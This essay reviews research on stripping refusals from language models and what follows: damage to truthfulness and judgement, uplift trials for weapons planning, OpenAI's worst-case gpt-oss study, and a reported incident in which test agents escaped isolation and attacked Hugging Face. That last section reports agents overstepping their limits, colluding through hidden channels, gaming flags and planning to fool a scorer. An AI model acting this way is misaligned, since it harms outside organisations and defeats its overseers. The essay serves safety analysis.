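Abliteration might change a model's character less than retraining does, because it gives the model no examples of bad conduct to imitate. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared it with two kinds of retraining, using the same Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) models. In supervised retraining, the model imitated harmful answers, and in reinforcement learning, a judge rewarded the model's own harmful answers. Models produced by all three methods scored roughly 4.6 to 5 on a five-point scale of harmful compliance, so differences in their other behaviour can't be due to one method failing to make the model comply.

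| Test | Model | Ordinary | Supervised retraining | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen | 71.3% | 9.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| School mathematics | Llama | 84.6% | 0.7% | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 62.9% | 45.9% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 55.0% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| Everyday moral judgement | Qwen | 72.3% | 55.1% | 72.7% | 68.1% |
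| Everyday moral judgement | Llama | 70.8% | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.9% |

Supervised retraining did by far the most damage, and the model lost nearly all its mathematical ability. Other researchers have retrained models on harmful answers without such losses, for example by adding mathematics problems to the data, so this model's low scores on moral judgement may reflect general damage from crude training. Reinforcement learning and abliteration make a fairer comparison, and neither consistently did less damage. On Llama, reinforcement learning lowered the TruthfulQA score by ten points, and abliteration lowered it by about four.

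The three methods also differed in how well the models could still judge requests as harmful. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to rate harmful requests by whether they broke safety rules, whether a safe assistant should refuse and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, both models rated the requests much as they had before, but answered them. After supervised retraining, the ratings fell sharply. The abliterated Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, while the abliterated Qwen's fell part of the way. Two models can therefore score the same on a compliance test but differ greatly in how well they recognize harmful requests.

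All of these methods are hard to confine to one subject. When Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning on requests from a single category of harm, the models became compliant across nearly all 16 categories they tested. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to remove refusals from one field by making a model's own refusals less likely. When they did this for general safety requests, refusals on cybersecurity fell from 93% to 13% in a Qwen model and from 67% to 10% in a Mistral model. Targeting cybersecurity instead affected other refusals less, though the Mistral model's refusals on safety still fell from 94% to 64%. Adding examples of refusals from other fields restored many of the lost refusals, but not all.

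Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread "emergent misalignment", but they measured only refusals. A model that stops refusing cybersecurity requests does not necessarily give malicious advice in response to harmless questions. The result matters more for the idea of giving security workers a model that stops refusing only in their field, since such a model may also stop refusing requests in other fields.

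### What abliteration does to truthfulness and judgement

Abliteration lowers scores more consistently on TruthfulQA than on other benchmarks. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a drop of 7.1 points, while scores for general knowledge, common sense and following instructions changed by no more than one point. Yet abliteration may also make a model more faithful to its source material. When the researchers examined summaries of criminal cases by hand, they found that the ordinary model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the abliterated model kept. TruthfulQA doesn't test for such omissions, which can make a model trained to avoid unpleasant subjects misleading.

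A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that a model has lost knowledge or that it is more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. The LessWrong post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* tries to separate these explanations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In an edited Qwen model, the probe was 86.7% accurate, down from 87.3% before the edit. But the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer to the false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%.

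The gap was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The edited Qwen made a false claim in response to 30.6% of questions, compared with 18.6% for the original. For example, the original said that nobody recorded who composed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", while the edited model confidently named someone. An edited Llama got worse by 5.5 percentage points, and an edited Gemma did not get worse.

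These figures should be treated with caution because LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post as the work of a language model, each model was edited only once, and the automated judges agreed only moderately with people. The Gemma result also conflicts with that of Wollschläger and colleagues, who found a large TruthfulQA loss in that family, though the two studies used different scoring. The post's explanation is plausible because it resembles Zhao and colleagues' result for harm, where the internal signal remained while behaviour changed.

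Fafuła offers evidence that abliteration affects more than truthfulness. He asked ordinary and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week. The ordinary models never refused this task, so there were no refusals to remove, but abliteration still changed the predictions. The abliterated Gemma predicted rises 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence rose only in Qwen, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.008 in Gemma.

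None of the models could forecast the market, so the edit had made them more optimistic without adding skill. A person who asks an abliterated model about investments, or about whether a symptom needs a doctor, may get more optimistic answers. Fafuła registered his prediction of this shift before he collected the data, which makes the finding more credible than his exploratory results. But the study is the work of one independent researcher, and both abliterated models came from the same maker.

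His checks also found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled his instructions to the model. He discarded the first results and reran the test with the correct template. The same problem could affect other studies of downloaded models, and researchers who don't check the template might wrongly attribute its effects to abliteration.

Informal reports disagree about how abliteration affects a model's character. The commenter who had experimented for a week found it "quite surgical" because it left the models' inclinations alone, though they still refused some requests. Khursheed and colleagues' abliterated Qwen3.5 showed some misalignment and agreed with delusions. They tested only one such model, so its faults may come from the way that version's maker edited it. On present evidence, abliteration usually changes character less than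 anti-refusal training does, but an edited model still gives somewhat different advice from the original.

### What regret after compliance shows

When a user questioned an answer that Jinx or helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had given to a harmful request, the model often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate, even though nothing had prevented it from refusing. A commenter on the post took this as a sign that refusal is mostly a surface response. One of the researchers replied that complying was the surface response in these models, since they returned to an ordinary assistant's values when pressed. The two then agreed that a model's sense of ethics might go deeper than its tendency to refuse.

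On a hopeful reading, anti-refusal training has changed the model's first response to a harmful request, but the model still evaluates what it has written and disapproves. Kabir and Tiganj's results partly support this. They added a prompt that asked models to consider, before answering, whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the harm score fell from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. These models could still recognize harm, and the prompt made that recognition affect their behavior. The same prompt had little effect on the models retrained with supervised learning, whose ratings of harm had collapsed.

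On a sceptical reading, a model's regret is a habit of speech. Assistants learn to apologize when a user questions them, and they may do so whether or not they have done anything wrong. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered a question with 46. When challenged, it praised the user for doubting it, apologized and changed its answer to 48. After researchers suppressed 20 of the model's internal units, it kept to its answers on all 30 questions they tried. At least in that model, apologizing did not require wrongdoing and depended on a small mechanism.

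The same work also shows the reverse, that a model can lose its stock refusal phrase and keep the judgement behind it. When the researchers suppressed units connected with refusal in another small Qwen model, it mostly stopped writing that it was unable to assist. Instead it called the requested act illegal and unethical, and it complied in only three of 520 answers. The refusal did not depend on its usual wording, so the easy removal of a phrase is poor evidence that no judgement lay behind it.

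Khursheed and colleagues also looked for signs of emotion inside their own Qwen models. They trained probes on short stories about different emotions, then applied them to the models' answers to paired questions, one harmless and one with a harmful purpose added. The "guilty" and "desperate" probes responded more strongly to the harmful answers, but the "calm" probe generally remained stronger than either. This makes it unlikely that the models were concealing strong distress behind calm answers. It does not establish even mild guilt, because the probes may respond to the subject of an answer rather than to emotion. The difference between harmless and harmful answers was also about as large in the character-trained models, which expressed regret less often. If the "guilty" activity produced the regret, the difference would probably be smaller in those models.

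A better test would vary the harmfulness of the answer separately from the tone of the question about it. Researchers could let a model give harmful and harmless answers, then ask about each in either a neutral or a reproachful tone. If R is the share of replies that express regret, two differences matter:

effect of harm = R(harmful, neutral) − R(harmless, neutral)

effect of reproach = R(harmless, reproachful) − R(harmless, neutral)

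Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model expresses regret about 60% of its harmful answers and 5% of its harmless ones when asked about them neutrally, and about 10% of its harmless ones when asked reproachfully. Harm raises the rate of regret by 55 percentage points and reproach raises it by 5, so the regret depends mainly on what the model did. If the three rates were 15%, 5% and 70%, harm would raise the rate by 10 points and reproach by 65, and the regret would look like a habit of giving in to criticism.

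A large effect of harm would still not prove that the model has values, because a model that recognizes harm could have simply learned that people expect an apology after it. The experiment would therefore need a second part, in which the model can act on its disapproval without being asked for an opinion. In a simulated office, it could find its earlier harmful answer in a draft message that it may send, edit or delete. Anti-refusal training consists of answering requests, so it would have given the model little practice in this choice. If the model still has values, it should delete or correct the harmful draft more often than a harmless one, even when doing so slows its task, whereas a model that has kept only the habit of apologizing should send both drafts and apologize when asked.

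Both parts would need a comparison with a character-trained model that rarely expresses regret. If that model also corrected the harmful draft, expressions of regret would be a poor guide to whether values survive training, because a model could keep its values without expressing regret. The reflection prompt needs a control as well, because asking whether a safe assistant should refuse strongly suggests the expected answer. Researchers could compare it with a prompt of the same length that asks the model to consider something else, such as the clarity of its answer. If harmful answers fell only under the original prompt, that would show that thinking about safety mattered, though some of the effect could still come from the hint.

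The two readings may each be right about different models. After reinforcement learning, Kabir and Tiganj's models kept a judgement of harm that could still change what they did, so regret from such a model would be based on that judgement. After supervised retraining, their models kept little of it, so an apology would more likely be habit. Neither kind of regret protects anyone the answer harms, because it comes after the user has the answer.

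## Tests of what the models can do for an attacker

An answer to a harmful request adds danger only if it is good enough to use, so developers test helpful-only models to find out whether their answers are. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, its models quickly became more helpful to trained scientists planning on paper. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, but it used models from mid-2025 and had too few successes to rule out a large benefit.

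### What a refusal hides

Suppose testers count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share r of the questions, regardless of how hard they are, then

measured score = (1 − r) × s,

where s is the score it would get by attempting everything. A model that refuses every question scores zero, however much it knows. A guarded model's score is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it after removing its refusals.

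How much a model's refusals affect its score depends on the test. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, test the model's reasoning version. The ordinary version refused every prompt in the long written tasks and the tasks that required tools. The helpful-only version scored 0.825 on a long virology task, almost the same as the helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On shorter knowledge tests, refusals were rare or absent, and the helpful-only versions often did worse than the ordinary ones.

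| SecureBio test | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, ordinary | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

Scores typically varied by one to three points between runs, so chance can't explain the gaps of 11 and 12 points on human pathogens. Anti-refusal training may have damaged the models' knowledge, or the two versions of each model may have differed in some other way. In either case, a tester who used only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated both models on that subject.

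For its automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, helpful-only or not. Picking the highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates ability. If four snapshots are equally able and their scores have a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about two points too high on average.

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every snapshot of a model. In the trials for Claude Mythos 5, most participants used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. The earlier version also showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

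Weak effort by the testers is harder to detect, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. An attacker with several months might write better instructions, connect the model to specialized software or train it further. For this reason, OpenAI describes its hacking scores for GPT-5 as probable lower bounds. A helpful-only model's score is also a lower bound, though usually closer to what the model can do.

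### Scientists planning on paper

Participants in Anthropic's uplift trials, most of whom have PhDs, produce written plans, so nobody handles dangerous material. In the trial for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a known virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol notable.

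| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six biologists who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

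The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. That may be chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Refusals could also explain part of Mythos Preview's advantage, since Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview groups helpful-only but not the Opus 4.6 group.

A fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 may matter more than it seems to. If failures occurred at random and independently, the chance of a protocol having none would be about

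e^(−m),

where m is the average number. This gives 0.14% for an average of 6.6, 1.4% for 4.3 and 17% for 1.8. The chance of a workable protocol would remain tiny for a long time and then rise quickly. The actual protocols varied less than this model assumes (all but two had at least four critical failures), so the chance at 4.3 was probably even lower than 1.4%. Anthropic adds that carrying out even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts.

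More than a dozen experts also rated Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several found it most helpful in the areas the user knew least about, though one warned that people may simply not notice mistakes outside their own field.

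In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This may be partly because the trial tested a helpful-only version, since Khursheed and colleagues found that such models often agree with a user's delusions. The ordinary model might criticize ideas better, but an attacker using a stripped model would probably have the same problem as the participants.

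Anthropic's results for Mythos 5, published in June, were stronger. Seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Those with the model generally rated its help as moderate, meaning that it made up for expertise they lacked. Their plans were plausible on paper but relied on untested physics and left problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. The model also gave invented figures as confidently as ones it had found, so the chemists could tell them apart only by recalculating them.

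Anthropic's strongest evidence about novel weapons came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams used the final Mythos 5 because it did not refuse the task.

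Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that conclusion, since generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But no teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would otherwise have won. It does suggest that a model can help substantially with a task it has no reason to refuse, and removing refusals would add little to that kind of help.

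### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. The company treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the first. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift on novel weapons even to well-resourced actors. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on such weapons and materially increase their chances of success, but it judged that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.6, was below the second threshold.

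Anthropic had changed its definition of the threshold between April and June. In April, a model would cross it if it could significantly help people make novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. By June, the model had to be able to replace the scarce experts such work depends on. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that Anthropic was wrong to present the change as a clarification.

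Anthropic said it revised the wording in April because, read literally, it would cover many models that merely make people more productive. That is a fair point, but the help Anthropic described in June goes well beyond general productivity. The verdicts alone do not show this change in the evidence.

Anthropic also assesses what would happen if someone got Mythos 5 without its safeguards. It thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of succeeding, for instance by stealing the weights, but it does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this. In September, Anthropic again released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

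These trials measure how much a model can help, not how much removing its refusals adds. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, so the difference includes everything AI has contributed since then. But p0 in the added-harm formula has to account for the guarded models that attackers can already use. Measuring the effect of refusals would take another group of biologists who use the same model with its refusals intact and can reword their questions. If they did nearly as well as the helpful-only group, stripping the model would add little on that task.

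### Novices in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the manual work, which is difficult to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do this work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

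The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

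The trial had so little power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Although it is good evidence against the forecasts, it is weak evidence that AI gave no uplift.

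Other results favoured the AI group:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

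The researchers chose the combined analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves less weight than the original test. Still, it fits the intermediate results, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The models appear to have been the companies' ordinary ones, which would still have had their trained refusals, so the results may not fully apply to models without refusals. A helpful-only model might have been more useful if refusals got in the participants' way, but it probably would not have solved their main problems. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have recognized the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

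The models dated from mid-2025, beginning with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August. Later models do considerably better on tests of knowledge. On SecureBio's virology test with images, o3 scored 42%, and Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview. But o3 had already scored nearly twice as high as human experts, and novices with access to it still mostly failed, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more success in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

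The trial is compatible with Anthropic's results because the two looked at different people doing different work. Making a weapon requires a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, so roughly

P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(carrying it out, given the plan).

Trials that assess only written plans can greatly overstate how much AI helps novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of people who can produce a sound plan from 1% to 20%, and that 10% of those who could plan without it can also carry the plan out. If the same 10% applied to everyone with a plan, overall success would rise from 0.1% to 2%. But people who need AI to write the plan are likely to be worse in the laboratory. If only 1% of them could carry it out, overall success would rise to 0.29%. Trials with novices, however, may be a poor guide to what experts could do with the same model.

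### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to estimate before release what attackers could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as such an attacker might.

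One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed the same. Other versions were also trained to improve at either hacking or biology, with a web browser for the biology training. OpenAI did not release any of them.

On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the experts' baseline of 20%. Part of this gain came from removing refusals and part from added ability. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

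For hacking, by contrast, anti-refusal training uncovered no hidden ability, because the released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Training on 264 hacking challenges produced at most a slight improvement on professional-level ones. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

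The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The version trained for biology scored one point higher than o3 on a test of hands-on knowledge and lower on the three other internal biology tests. The versions trained for hacking never beat o3. The biology version was generally stronger than the other open-weight models, but on most biology tests at least one of those models was about as good as gpt-oss had been before the extra training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the trained versions did not reach its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

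Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. In biology, they used a helpful-only o3 to represent the most an attacker could extract from the closed model, although that version often scored lower than ordinary o3 in SecureBio's tests. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because gpt-oss mostly failed to match even the helpful-only version.

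SecureBio's own tests were somewhat less reassuring. On average, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This is still a small advance on what was available, but that judgment is unlikely to hold for long. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned that a series of small advances could add up to a dangerous level of ability.

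The study also tested a weak form of data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it took from several biology datasets. The team removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and compared the two. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, however, had gaps in their knowledge. This suggests that a developer has to leave out dangerous material almost entirely, since a model can learn the same facts from half as many documents.

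### How soon an ability becomes public

A helpful-only test inside a company can give early warning of what stripped public models will be able to do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The delay between a company's first use of an ability and the arrival of a model that anyone can strip is then roughly

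delay = time in internal use + open-weight lag + time to remove refusals.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after six weeks of internal use. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counted from the announcement, they would reach similar ability on cyber tasks between early August and early November. Removing their refusals would add little time if it is as easy as it was for most earlier models.

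A closed model's lead therefore offers only temporary protection. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, a public model may be able to do it within a year, even if closed models have improved further by then. The risk to a victim depends on whether the attacker's model is good enough, and a better model held by someone else reduces that risk only if defenders use it.

But the estimate is an average over particular tasks, and the dates above are an extrapolation. An open model might match a closed one on short exercises and fall behind on long attacks, where small errors accumulate. The lag could also grow if developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, or shrink if one of them released a frontier model. Anyone can download an open model, but the largest ones need expensive hardware to run, though attackers could rent it.

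A lag in hacking also doesn't establish that there is a lag in biology. The closest comparison is gpt-oss, which roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's release. It reached that level only after costly training by OpenAI, which had built both models, so other developers might take longer. A few months' delay also helps defenders less in biology, because developing and distributing a new vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than finding and repairing software flaws, many of which can be fixed in that time.

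## Agents that ran with safeguards reduced

Testers who want to know how well a model can hack usually switch off the protections that would stop it from trying. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) in two such tests attacked real people and organizations without being asked to. These incidents are limited evidence that a model without constraints will do harm unasked, because none of the models is known to have been helpful-only, and in the larger incident the agents' behavior had more to do with what training had rewarded than with missing refusals.

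### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began a batch of runs on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated these runs in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one apart from the others and from the internet. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

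About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in software they shared. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used both login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

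An internal research prototype powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, powered the rest. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, and the company never intended to release it.

### What OpenAI had reduced

Four protections that OpenAI uses in its products were missing or weaker in these runs.

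| Protection | What it normally does | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber refusals | Lead the model to decline harmful hacking requests | Reduced |
| Production classifiers | Detect and block high-risk hacking | Off |
| Production system prompt | Tells the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harm | Absent |
| Automatic review | Has a second model check risky actions before they run | Absent |

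In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals". The statement did not explain whether OpenAI had changed the models' training, which would have weakened a built-in constraint, or had only removed separate filters that would have blocked requests, which would not.

As far as the investigators could establish, neither model was helpful-only. Sol was the publicly deployed model with its cyber classifiers turned off. Wijk and colleagues understood that the prototype was neither helpful-only nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, though OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

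Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests from users, but no user asked for an attack on Hugging Face. To prevent the attack, an agent would have had to apply the same caution to its own plan.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's July statement described the agents as fixated on solving ExploitGym and breaking into Hugging Face for the answers. The independent investigators found a stranger motive. Each ExploitGym task hides a code, called a flag, that an agent submits to prove that its attack worked. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flags without carrying out the attacks.

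The agents held back from submitting the calculated flags because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Many therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face had information about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks.

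The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60% joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

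The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One explained that it would continue anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

A few agents limited what they would do. One decided that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart the company's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped it. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

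These exceptions suggest that the agents still had some constraints. They could recognize wrongdoing and occasionally acted on it, but they usually put finishing the task or helping other agents first. Zhao and colleagues had found that much smaller models could keep an internal signal of harm even after they stopped refusing. The Hugging Face agents showed a similar gap between judgement and action, although nobody had stripped their constraints.

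### The same conduct in ordinary training

OpenAI found earlier versions of this conduct in training tasks from May that were unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files. It spent a long time looking for a way round the block and tried to break through the shared software to reach the files. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent looking for the same database used an exposed Hugging Face credential. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the shared software, partly by pooling what they had learned.

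Nobody had asked for anything harmful in these tasks, so even a model with its refusals intact would have had nothing to refuse. But the May runs don't show how agents behave with all safeguards in place, because OpenAI often omits its production safeguards during training.

Some training tasks had rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the computer and changed the time. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the prototype and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as passing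 data to other agents, had also risen sharply.

ExploitGym then gave the agents many tasks that they could not complete honestly. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ratio between the two rates of discussion is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the whole test, so their absence cannot explain the difference. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

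OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both alignment and security. The security failure included missed warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using shared software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the company discovered that agents had gained administrator access to that software. It fixed the flaw and resumed testing two days later, but new agents soon found another way through.

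On 19 July, agents running on an internal model other than the prototype found material left over from the attack and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's systems.

### Would the usual protections have stopped it?

OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. That is likely, since the test requires working attacks, but the classifiers would have flagged the authorized work for the same reason. They might have prevented the incident by making the test impossible to run.

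Automatic review is better suited to distinguishing permitted hacking from an attack on an outsider. When OpenAI ran such a review on transcripts from the incident, the review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging, but testing on past transcripts cannot show what persistent agents would have done after a reviewer blocked them.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of the lighter prompts typical of research could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't report the underlying rates or name the model tested. It may not have been the prototype, which OpenAI had stopped running on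 25 July.

If participation in the message board had fallen by the same factor, about 12 agents would have joined instead of 1,200. Twelve might still have caused trouble, because a single agent found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. But much of the later work depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, so the attack might have shrunk by more than a hundredfold or never started.

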